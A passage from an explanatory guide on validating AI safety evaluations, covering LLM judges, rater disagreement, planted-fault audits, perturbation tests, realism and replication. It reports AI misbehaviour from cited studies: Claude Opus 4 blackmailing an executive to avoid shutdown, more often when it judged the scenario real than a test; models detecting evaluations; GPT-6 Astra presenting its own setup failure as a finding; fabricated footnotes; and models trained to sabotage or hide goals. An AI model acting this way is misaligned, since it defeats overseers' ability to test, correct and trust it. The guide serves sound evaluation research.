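3. **Have two people score a sample independently.** Neither should see the other's marks or the judge's. When harmful answers are rare, a random sample will contain too few of them. The assessor could instead have people read all 20 answers that the judge marked harmful and a random 60 of the 180 it passed. Each of those 60 then stands for three answers, so if the raters find four harmful ones among them, the judge probably missed about 12 in total.
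4. **Report agreement for each criterion.** Give the counts, the raw agreement, a suitable statistic with its interval, and the number of items, all from before any discussion.
5. **Settle the disputes.** Raters can talk them through or ask a third person to decide, but the original marks should stay on record. The settled marks can then serve to check the judge and correct its reported rate.

For company policies, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposes grades from A to F on seven criteria, and suggests applying them through surveys, audits or Delphi studies. In a Delphi study, experts grade separately, see a summary of everyone's grades and reasons, and then grade again. This keeps the first round independent while adding the advantages of discussion, and makes it harder for one senior expert to sway the others. But experts may also move towards the average because it is the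 average, in which case the final round will overstate how much they agree.

### When raters have good reasons to disagree

Raters sometimes disagree even when they understand the rubric perfectly, but this procedure treats disagreement as a fault to fix. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced a collection of safety ratings for studying such disagreement. According to *SimBench* (2025), one part of it contains 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The 173 raters came from the United States and India, and each question received about 72 ratings. In one conversation, the chatbot tells someone who has been chatting pleasantly that they don't have to talk to it. Raters had to say whether this was unsafe for any reason, and sensible people could plausibly give either answer.

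Most safety tests use far fewer raters per item and keep only the majority label. Suppose 40% of people would find a reply unsafe. A panel of three would label it safe about 65% of the time and unsafe otherwise, and either label would hide the split. With 72 ratings, the assessor can estimate the 40% to within about 11 percentage points and compare groups. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes the dataset as treating differences of opinion as diversity rather than bias.

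That approach could also excuse careless raters and vague rubrics, so an assessor needs evidence that a disagreement is real. One test is to ask the same people again a few weeks later, since careless marks are more likely to change than considered opinions. Another is to clarify the rubric and see whether the disagreement disappears. If raters from one country mostly agree with each other but not with raters from another, carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

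Sometimes the disagreement is within one person's mind. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that a rater may think both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, but most rating tasks force a choice. They describe the marks on an item as the result of three things:

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the share of raters who hold each view, including the view that both answers are reasonable. E represents slips of attention, and F represents how raters choose when they think more than one answer is reasonable. O is the resulting share of marks for each answer. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that slips and choices follow the same pattern for all raters.

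Suppose 20 out of 100 raters think an answer is definitely harmful, 40 think it is definitely harmless, and 40 could defend either mark. If the undecided raters all choose "harmless", 20% of the marks will be "harmful". If they all choose "harmful", 60% will be. The raters' opinions are the same in both cases. An LLM judge that shares those opinions but chooses the other mark when in doubt will seem to disagree with the raters, and a worse judge that chooses the same mark as they do when in doubt will seem better.

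This can lead an assessor to choose the wrong judge. Guerdan and colleagues used five commercial language models to rate the toxicity of online comments. The judge they chose with the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for raters who found both answers reasonable. Adding a "maybe" option, or letting raters tick every answer they consider reasonable, would collect the missing information with little extra effort.

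Some disagreements should not be settled by vote. Chemists should judge whether a recipe would produce a nerve agent, and one chemist who knows it would work outweighs 70 members of the public who think it looks harmless. Whether a joke about a religion is offensive depends much more on whom you ask, so it makes sense to report how many people in each group objected.

To turn these opinions into a rate of harmful answers, the assessor needs a threshold. The chat model might score 10% if an answer counts as harmful when half the raters object, but 18% if a fifth is enough. Guerdan and colleagues treat the threshold as a policy decision. The assessor should set the threshold before the test, because a company that sees both figures first has a reason to prefer the lower one.

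## Testing an audit tool on cases whose answer is known

Once people have decided which answers are harmful, the assessor can count how many the judge mislabels. The assessor can test a whole audit tool the same way, by running it on some models known to be faulty and others known to be sound before trusting its findings about an unfamiliar model. Sensitivity is the share of faulty models that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of sound models that it clears. The assessor needs both figures, because a tool that flags every model has perfect sensitivity and one that flags none has perfect specificity.

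### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a tool catches 80% of faulty models and clears 95% of sound ones, and 2% of all models are faulty. This is what to expect from 1,000 models:

| | Alarm | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty models | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound models | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All models | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms, about a quarter, are correct. The tool rarely flags a sound model, but there are so many sound models that false alarms outnumber true ones. If 20% of models were faulty, 80% of the tool's alarms would be correct. The share of cases that are faulty is called the base rate, and nobody knows it for serious hidden faults in AI models. An assessor can still calculate the table for several plausible base rates and report all the results.

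When faults are rare, improving a tool's specificity can increase the share of its alarms that are correct more than improving its sensitivity. Raising the tool's specificity from 95% to 99% would make 62% of its alarms correct, compared with 29% if its sensitivity rose from 80% to 100% instead.

An alarm that raises the estimated chance of a fault from 2% to 25% is still useful. It justifies a closer look by another method, but it would be a poor reason by itself to block a release.

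### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

In one comparison, a person marked 20 of the 200 answers harmful, and the judge flagged 10 of those. The judge also flagged 10 of the other 180. If the person's marks are correct, the judge has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 94%.

Now suppose the judge marks 5% of a new model's answers harmful. It gives that mark to about 5.6% of harmless answers by mistake, so 5% is roughly what a model with no harmful answers at all would get. The reported rate mixes correct marks with false alarms:

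reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to LLM judges:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the new model, the formula gives (0.05 + 0.944 − 1) ÷ (0.5 + 0.944 − 1), or about −1%. A negative rate is impossible, so the assessor reports zero. The estimate is also very uncertain, because the judge's error rates come from only 200 marked answers. If the new test also has 200 answers, the 95% interval from Lee and colleagues' method runs from 0% to about 10%.

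This judge overstates low rates of harmful answers and understates high ones. If 40% of a model's answers were harmful, the judge would report about 23%. It gives the right figure only when the true rate is 10%, which is why its total matched the person's for the first model.

The correction needs a fair amount of human marking. Lee and colleagues consider a judge that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and that has marked 30% of a model's answers correct. Even if the judge has marked an unlimited number of answers, people have to mark about 200 to get an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. When harmful answers are rare, marking more harmless ones usually reduces the uncertainty most, because a small error in the specificity then matters more than a large one in the sensitivity.

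### When the correction makes things worse

The formula assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the new answers as on the ones people marked. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to study scientific peer review, where GPT-5.4 judged whether points from different reviewers were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the study applied those error rates to 65,704 pairs. The paper lists the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation.

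The judge that passes any answer with a disclaimer violates this assumption. It catches half of the first model's harmful answers, so the correction rightly doubles that model's rate from 10% to 20%. But it catches all of the rival model's harmful answers, because that model never uses disclaimers. An assessor who applied the first model's 50% sensitivity to the rival would double the rival's correct rate of 15% to 30%. The first model, which is actually the more harmful of the two, would then appear safer by 10 percentage points instead of 5.

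This also happens with real judges. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge two other models' answers to biology questions. The judge's sensitivity plus its specificity, minus 1, was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other, where random guessing would give 0. The correction formula divides by this figure, so a small value magnifies every error. In one biology comparison, correcting both models with shared error rates gave a confident result in favour of the worse model. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each model before sharing its error rates, which requires much of the labour that sharing was meant to save.

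A low failure rate reported by a very weak judge can be close to meaningless. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If it also caught a fifth of individual failures and raised no false alarms, a reported rate of 2% would mean a true rate of 10%. The paper calls this calculation illustrative, because recognising a fifth of the patterns is not the same as catching a fifth of the failures. It concludes more cautiously that a near-zero rate from such a judge reveals little until people have checked some of the answers the judge passed.

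### Planting faults in models

Nobody has a list of released models with confirmed hidden faults against which to check an audit tool. Anthropic's *Petri* reports that, at launch, the company ran its automated auditor of the same name on 14 leading models with 111 starting instructions and found deception and cooperation with misuse, among other behaviours. The results show that Petri can find such behaviours, but without a list of known faults they don't show what share it missed.

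Researchers therefore train or instruct a model to behave badly in a particular way, then check whether an auditor who hasn't been told about the behaviour can find it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, tested three automated auditors this way. One investigated a model with a hidden goal and identified the goal in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings. Another wrote tests for a named behaviour, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third looked for any worrying behaviour and found 7 of the 10 that researchers had planted. With only 10 cases, the 95% interval for this success rate runs from about 40% to 89%. A person also had to read the many suspicious transcripts this auditor produced, so the 70% is the success rate of the tool and a human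 reader together.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the largest set of planted faults so far for *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An automated investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with 10 guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

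The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access, 58.0% with its best tool, which had another model write many varied text openings for the target to continue, and 30.9% with transcripts from Petri. Petri helped with some faults. It raised the number of successful runs out of 64 from 17 to 41 for models that agree with users' mistakes, but lowered it from 60 to 37 for models that withhold information to protect animals. Investigators who read Petri's summaries asked the model far fewer questions of their own. For a model that grew steadily more excitable, the summaries described the problem directly, but investigators still mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues used Petri's first version with its default instructions, which focus on high-stakes sabotage, so a version set up for these faults might have done better.

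These results are a good reason to test the whole procedure, including whoever reads the tool's output, rather than one component. But they measure only sensitivity. All 56 models had a planted fault, and the scoring did not penalize the investigator for its nine or ten wrong guesses, so an investigator that listed the same 10 common faults every time could do quite well.

### Including sound models

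A better test mixes faulty and sound models and hides which are which. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two that they had not trained to do so. Petri held thousands of conversations with the models, and a researcher then studied the results for up to two hours and classified all five models correctly. Coin tosses would achieve this about 3% of the time, so the result is probably not luck. But two sound models are too few to establish specificity, since an auditor who clears only a quarter of sound models would clear both about 6% of the time.

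Petri's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts. Petri had scored most of these correctly, but averaging their scores with all the others hid the evidence. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* tested its tool for false alarms. The tool looks for differences in behaviour between two models, so the team gave it the same model twice. Any difference it reported was a false alarm, and the team describes the rate of these as low.

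Sometimes a case assumed to be sound is faulty. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool of the same name that measures how often a model shows a chosen behaviour. The researchers compared ten models instructed to misbehave with the same models without the instruction, and the tool separated nine of the ten pairs. When they read the transcripts for the tenth pair, which tested self-promotion, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the one told to. The score of nine out of ten would not have revealed that the tool was right and the expected answer was wrong.

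### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Nobody knows how well these detection rates carry over to faults that arise by accident, and there are reasons to expect they carry over poorly. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind leaves traces that may make a fault easier to find. Their results also varied with how the fault was planted. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations. Both groups covered the same 14 behaviours.

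Training can also change a model in unintended ways. Arcadia Alignment's *Your model organisms might be fried* examined smaller, Qwen-based versions of the AuditBench models. In 15.2% of 18,584 outputs, the models mentioned the fictional company or model from their training documents, often when the question had nothing to do with AI. Many of the models with planted faults were also worse at following instructions than the originals. In the comments, one of AuditBench's makers replied that their main results used the Llama versions and that the Qwen versions had an unusual training format. Another commenter accepted that the planted behaviours were too conspicuous for testing auditors but thought the evidence of wider damage was weak.

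Side effects can help or hinder an auditor. They revealed some faults in the Qwen models, but in the sabotage test all five models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones, and this general misbehaviour hid two of the saboteurs in the averages. Google DeepMind's tool failed to detect that a model had been trained to assume its user was a woman, but correctly reported that the model wrote shorter, plainer answers. The team blames the model rather than the tool. That is reasonable for a tool meant to find any difference, but an auditor using it to look for bias would still have missed the assumption about gender.

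Planted faults are therefore better for comparing tools on the same models than for estimating how much a real audit missed. AuditBench can support the conclusion that one tool beats another on these models, but it doesn't support the claim that the audit would have caught 58% of hidden faults.

### Changing test items to see whether the score moves

An assessor can also create cases with known answers by editing test items. The assessor in the running example could take 20 answers that experts have confirmed as harmful and add "for educational purposes only" to a copy of each. The correct mark doesn't change, because the harmful content is still there. If the judge flags the originals but passes the copies, it has a fault, which the assessor can detect without knowing the cause beforehand.

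A perturbation test applies this idea to a whole benchmark. Some edits, such as changing the layout or rewording a question, should not change the result. Others reverse the property being tested and should usually change it. A request for help poisoning a neighbour's dog should get a refusal however the user words it, but a request for help protecting the dog from poison should get an answer. If rewording changes the model's behaviour as much as reversing the meaning does, the benchmark is probably measuring how the model responds to wording.

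These tests need few new human marks, and evaluators increasingly offer them as evidence that a benchmark is valid. But they also need a lot of code, which can contain errors.

### Five failures in one audit

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, recorded what went wrong in their own perturbation tests. They tested two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on 200 items from each of five safety benchmarks. For each pair of model and benchmark, they calculated a ratio:

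ratio = change from edits that reverse the meaning ÷ change from edits to format or wording

The ratio's denominator is the larger of the format and wording changes, with a minimum of 0.01. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the model responds more to meaning than to presentation. The researchers found five kinds of failure, none of which a reader could have detected from the reported ratios.

| Failure | What happened | Figures |
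|---|---|---|
| Edits don't reach the scorer | The team fixed one file, but the scorer built its questions in another | 100% of format edits to TruthfulQA and BBQ had no effect; checking the wrong file gave 0.2% and 1.8% |
| Software can't read the answers | Pattern-matching code looked for the chosen option in free text | It read 44% of Qwen's TruthfulQA answers and marked the other 56% wrong |
| Scoring breaks the benchmark's rules | The code treated the stereotyped sentence as correct in CrowS-Pairs | Mistral's 99% looked like fairness but meant that it nearly always preferred the stereotype |
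| Error bars ignore pairing | The code resampled original and edited items separately | An interval 26.4 wide around a ratio of about 9.5 |
| The ratio doesn't suit the benchmark | BBQ tests for bias, so swapping social groups should not change a fair model's answers | Qwen's answers changed by 0.00, and it scored 34% where guessing gives 33% |

The scoring failure took two other forms. In TruthfulQA, the correct options always came first, and Qwen got a perfect score in one run. In ToxiGen, which tests whether models recognise toxic statements, the code looked for the two possible answers among the model's 50 most probable next tokens. Usually neither was there, so the code returned a default answer, and format and wording edits appeared to have exactly zero effect. The team had introduced this bug while fixing an earlier one and noticed it only because they inspected the raw probabilities.

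The evidence for the error-bar failure is the weakest because the figure comes from a Llama model that the team later dropped, and they never calculated the interval both ways on the same results. In the BBQ result, a change of zero could mean that Qwen treats groups equally or that it is guessing. The ratio can't distinguish the two, which is a limitation of the measure rather than a coding error.

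Seven of the ten pairs got a different verdict after the repairs. Li and colleagues then propose six checks that an audit should pass before anyone relies on it:

1. More than 80% of the edits change what the scorer receives, and any pattern-matching code can read at least 95% of the answers.
2. The model's score on the original items beats guessing by at least two standard errors.
3. Format or wording edits change the score by at least 0.02, so that the ratio does not divide by almost nothing.
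4. The error bars keep each original item together with its edited versions.
5. The report explains whether a good model's answers should change or stay the same when the meaning is reversed.
6. After each repair, someone inspects the scorer's raw output and adds a test that would fail if the bug returned.

None of the ten pairs passed all six:

| Benchmark | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | Ineligible: edits miss the scorer | Ineligible: edits miss the scorer |
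| BBQ (bias) | Failed: barely beats guessing | Ineligible: ratio doesn't suit the benchmark |
| XSTest (needless refusals) | Scorer not validated | Failed: too close to guessing, and edits change too little |
| ToxiGen (toxic statements) | Scorer not validated | Scorer not validated |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | Exploratory: ratio 13.0 | Exploratory: ratio 8.3 |

These results don't show that the five benchmarks are bad. No pair could have passed, whatever its results, because the team had proposed the fifth and sixth checks but not fully put them into practice. The main results also come from two small models, one prompt template and one random seed, though a further check with three seeds suggested that the choice of seed didn't change any verdict. The thresholds, such as 0.02, are the team's practical choices. The researchers looked only at their own code, so the study shows that such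 failures happen but not how common they are in other audits.

Even the two best results look doubtful. On TruthfulQA, reversing the meaning changed whether the answer was marked correct on essentially every question for both models, although each had answered only about half of the originals correctly. A model that ignored the edit and repeated its answers would produce this pattern if the answer key had been reversed, because every mark would flip. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio measures the size of a change but not its direction, and that a scoring error could produce a large ratio.

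They ask auditors to publish a log of every bug they found, with the figures before and after the repair. Such a log would help readers, but it would cover only the bugs that somebody noticed. An auditor can also damage a copy of the benchmark on purpose, for example by reversing a tenth of its answer key, and check whether the audit reports a problem. Li and colleagues considered planting faults in their code, but point out that this tests only for faults somebody has thought of. They had not anticipated their ToxiGen bug, which they found by reading the output.

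## Checking whether test results hold in real use

Even if an assessor repairs the judge, balances the requests and catches every planted fault, the result may not predict what the chat model will do after release. The tool sends each request once, as a single message, to a model that can only write text. A customer might spend an evening sending messages about the same request, or connect the model to an email account first. The result has external validity only if the rate stays close to 10% under those conditions.

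### How a test differs from use

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks have to run quickly and automatically, which limits them to tidy tasks with definite answers. Its main example is GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, yet AI's effects on the economy remained small. Slow adoption by companies could also explain the small effects, so they are weak evidence against GDPval.

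Real users try again after a refusal. If each attempt at a harmful request had an independent 10% chance of success, someone who tried five times would have a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts at the same request are rarely independent, which lowers this figure, but a user who learns from each refusal could raise it.

Real work also takes longer than most tests. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, will finish a 100-step job without an error only 37% of the time.

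Once a model has tools, its mistakes can do damage directly. An Epoch AI writer asked an agent to copy an article into a newsletter program. The agent made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers. Average scores don't show how much damage each error does. Suppose one agent gets 10% of refunds wrong by $5, and another gets 1% wrong by $1,000. The second is more accurate, but its errors cost an average of $10 per refund, compared with 50 cents for the first.

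### Equal on an index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly tied it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) describes a study in which Epoch gave these two models and four others tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On every task, all six models fell short of the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

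In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) score a model's work by the share of rubric items it meets, using the items on which Epoch would judge an employee. Epoch could hand a task over to a model that scores 100%, but at any lower score a person has to find and fix the mistakes. A model that scores 65% isn't necessarily 65% of the way to taking over the task, because it may have met the easier items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

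In the November results, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, but in research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and were poor at picking out the important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a good reason to grade by hand.

A tie on the index can hide different strengths. Lee's earlier comparison, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. An employer who needs a model for software engineering could therefore choose the wrong one by looking only at the total.

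The 17-point gap is uncertain, partly because the October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the gap varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for similar work would run from about 4 to 30 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval would include zero. All the tasks also come from one small research organisation, whose staff have their own views on what a good chart or article looks like.

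The finding that no model met the standard on any task should also be interpreted with caution. In the October round, Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, no model will pass any task, however good models become. It would be more informative to keep those tasks and report what share of the original set models can now do.

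Another work-based test put the two models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 14 specialist suppliers, in fields such as chip design, law and biology. They chose fields where they expect the most capable models to be most valuable, and left out others, including government. Both rankings may be right for the work they cover, so a public agency should probably test the models on its own tasks.

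### What average accuracy hid

Even on a fixed set of tasks, average accuracy leaves out much of what a user needs to know. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. They used twelve measures of reliability, adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and sorted into four groups.

| Group | Question | How to measure it |
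|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Compare results, steps and resources over repeated runs |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Reword instructions, rearrange data, simulate errors and timeouts |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it will fail? | Compare its stated confidence with its results |
| Safety | How serious are its failures? | Check transcripts against fixed rules and grade each breach |

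The team ran each task five times. Suppose two agents are both 70% accurate. One always completes the same 70% of the tasks, and the other has a 70% chance of completing any task on each run. The first will get all five runs right on 70% of the tasks, and the second on 17%.

Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled real technical faults, such as a service that timed out, yet failed when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Most couldn't distinguish the tasks they would complete from those they would fail, so a company can't rely on them to ask for help at the right moment. On τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. A language model found these violations by reading the transcripts, so the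 count depends on that model's accuracy.

Some of the agents' apparent unreliability came from errors in τ-bench's answer key, which make an agent look overconfident when it is confident and correct. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, predictability scores rose for almost every agent. They describe their findings as preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks.

The measures are a useful addition, but they still come from laboratory tests, in which researchers choose which faults to simulate and which instructions to reword. Real users will encounter other faults and word their instructions in other ways. The reliability an agent needs also depends on how it is used. An agent with 90% accuracy may be helpful to an employee who checks its work but would be a poor choice to run unattended.

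### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given a random example from a test and another from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test example as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

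A model that recognises a test gets a misleading safety score only if it behaves differently as a result. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 worked in a fictional company and could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The researchers had it first consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was being tested. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because the researchers did not control what the model believed. Claude Opus 4 is now well out of date, so an assessor would need to repeat the measurement on current models.

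In the running example, suppose the chat model recognises 120 of the 200 requests as tests and refuses them all. Its 20 harmful answers then came from the other 80 requests, a rate of 25%. If real requests are otherwise similar but never look like tests, 25% is a better forecast of the rate of harmful answers in real use than the 10% measured across all 200 requests.

The assessor could check whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test by sending each request in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test, such as a made-up company name, and one with realistic details. A higher rate of harmful answers to the realistic version would suggest that the original 10% is too low. Checking the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test also helps, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

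Evaluators try to remove signs that a model is being tested by making tests more realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test based on a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. However, a developer that knows which incident a test imitates can train a model to avoid that mistake, and the model may still go too far in other ways. A 0% result also doesn't rule out rare failures.

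Developers can also build tests from records of real use. They take a conversation, remove personal details, cut it off before the model's reply and have a new model continue it. Because the messages come from real users, there are fewer signs of a test. The method works less well for agents, because the developer has to simulate the user's files and accounts, and the simulation may reveal that it is a test.

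### What realistic tests gain and lose

Each of the main ways to make a test more realistic also makes it harder to repeat.

| Method | Gain in realism | Loss in reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended work tasks | Messy files, vague goals and professional standards | Graders disagree, and the files may be confidential |
| Studies of people using the system | Users' skills, mistakes and misplaced trust | A new group of people may behave differently |
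| Field tests | A real setting over days or weeks | Users, workload and software all change during the test |
| Deployment data | What users do when nobody has set them a task | Outsiders rarely have access, and privacy rules limit sharing |

Open-ended tasks can give very different results from ordinary benchmarks. In October 2025, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety tested agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as product design and game development. A panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the work. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects (about six) and the last, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 0.8% (about two). The study was good evidence that agents of that time failed nearly all such work, but a difference of about four projects is weak evidence about which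 agent was better.

Agents have improved considerably since then, but people still have to grade them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that a judge must open the files in professional software and assess them as a client would, which is what current agents do worst. In one project, GPT-5.5 produced a fake image of a 3D design, and a judge could detect this only by opening the design file. OpenAI found a smaller problem with GDPval, whose automated grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other.

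How evaluators combine the grades also matters. AA-Briefcase gives models projects that would take people several weeks, with thousands of scattered emails, chat messages and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the leader, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the 91 tasks. Its average across criteria could still be fairly high. A model with an independent 85% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria would meet all 20 about 4% of the time.

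Realistic tasks can also become less useful for testing once they are public. Mercor, a company that sells expert-made training data, wrote a private extension of GDPval and tested five models on both versions. Their scores were 13 to 27 points lower on the private tasks. Claude Fable 5 came last on the public version, with 78.6%, but first on the private one, with 65.3%. The private tasks may be harder, but that would not easily explain why the ranking changed. Developers may have tuned some models to the public tasks. Mercor benefits when people distrust public benchmarks, so an independent team should repeat the comparison.

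Studies of people using a model can reveal effects that no test of the model alone would show. In early 2025, the research group METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 real tasks, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Those AI tools are long out of date, and a similar study today could easily find that AI saves time. But the fact that the programmers misjudged their own speed is a good reason not to use customers' impressions as the only evidence that a system works.

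Such studies are expensive, and small ones are imprecise. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether the chat model helps amateurs plan a harmless stand-in for a dangerous experiment. Of the 50 amateurs who use the model, 30% succeed, compared with 20% of the 50 who work without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 points worse with the model to 27 points better, so the study can't show whether the model helped.

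Field trials measure rare harms poorly. If one conversation in 1,000 includes a harmful request, a trial with 10,000 conversations will contain about 10 such requests. A model that complies with 10% of them would give about one harmful answer, or quite possibly none. A test set of 200 harmful requests measures how often the model complies much better. The trial can show what the test set leaves out, such as how people reword a refused request and which files they attach, and the assessor can use this to write the next 200 requests.

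### NIST's ARIA programme and TEVV-Athlon draft

NIST has tried to combine these methods in its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), launched in 2024. ARIA examines an AI application at three levels: model testing, red-teaming (people deliberately try to make it break its rules) and field testing (people use it under more ordinary conditions). The pilot used low-risk scenarios, including one in which an application had to discuss television programmes without giving away their plots. This is a safe stand-in for withholding dangerous information, but an application that keeps plots secret may still reveal dangerous information.

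Testing the same application at all three levels helps show where a laboratory result stops holding. If the application withholds secret information in the model tests but reveals it to ordinary users, the model tests have missed a problem. But study participants have less at stake than real customers, so even ARIA's field tests only partly reproduce real use.

In August 2026, NIST released a draft with a broader aim, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation starts from its own objectives and chooses "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure. For the chat model, one event might be the 200 requests and another a month of supervised use by bank customers. NIST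 took comments until 6 October and asked, among other things, which kinds of testing the framework fails to cover.

An assessment built around one bank's customers should predict that bank's experience better than a general benchmark. But if every organisation designs its own assessment, a regulator can't compare the results, and a company could choose events that its model is likely to pass. Regulators could reduce both problems by requiring every organisation to include the same few events, and by asking each to publish the other events it has chosen before testing starts.

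## Replicating audits and evaluations independently

Even a test that closely matches real use can contain a mistake that the team running it doesn't notice. A second team can check the 10% rate in the running example in three ways. It can recalculate the rate from the saved answers and marks, send the same 200 requests to the same model again, or write its own requests and use its own judge. The first two, re-analysis and re-running, test whether the result is reproducible. A check is a replication only if it uses new requests or a new judge.

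| Check | What agreement shows | What disagreement may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Re-analysing the original data | The figure follows from the data | A processing mistake, or a choice that the original team didn't report |
| Re-running the original test | The result wasn't peculiar to one run or one computer | Different settings, a changed model or chance |
| Testing the conclusion with new data or methods | The conclusion doesn't depend on the original items or scorer | Either test is wrong, or the two measure different things |

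The judge that ignores disclaimers could pass a re-analysis and a re-run, but a team with a better judge would get 20%.

Two results can also differ by chance, often by more than people expect. If a second team wrote its own 200 requests of the same kind, its rate would fall between about 4% and 16% in 95% of cases, because both teams' figures have sampling error. A rate of 15% would therefore not contradict the original 10%. Nor has a replication necessarily failed because its result isn't statistically significant. If the original study only just reached the 5% significance level, and its estimate was exactly right, a repeat of the same size would reach that level only about half the time.

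### COMPAS: an error that three years of re-analysis missed

ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, used public records requests to get COMPAS scores for more than 11,000 people awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida. Its journalists matched the scores with arrest records up to the end of March 2016, and published the data along with their finding of racial bias. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, could then calculate its preferred measure of fairness from the same files, which began the dispute over the two measures. Other researchers used the files to test new definitions of fairness, and the data became perhaps the most widely used in the field.

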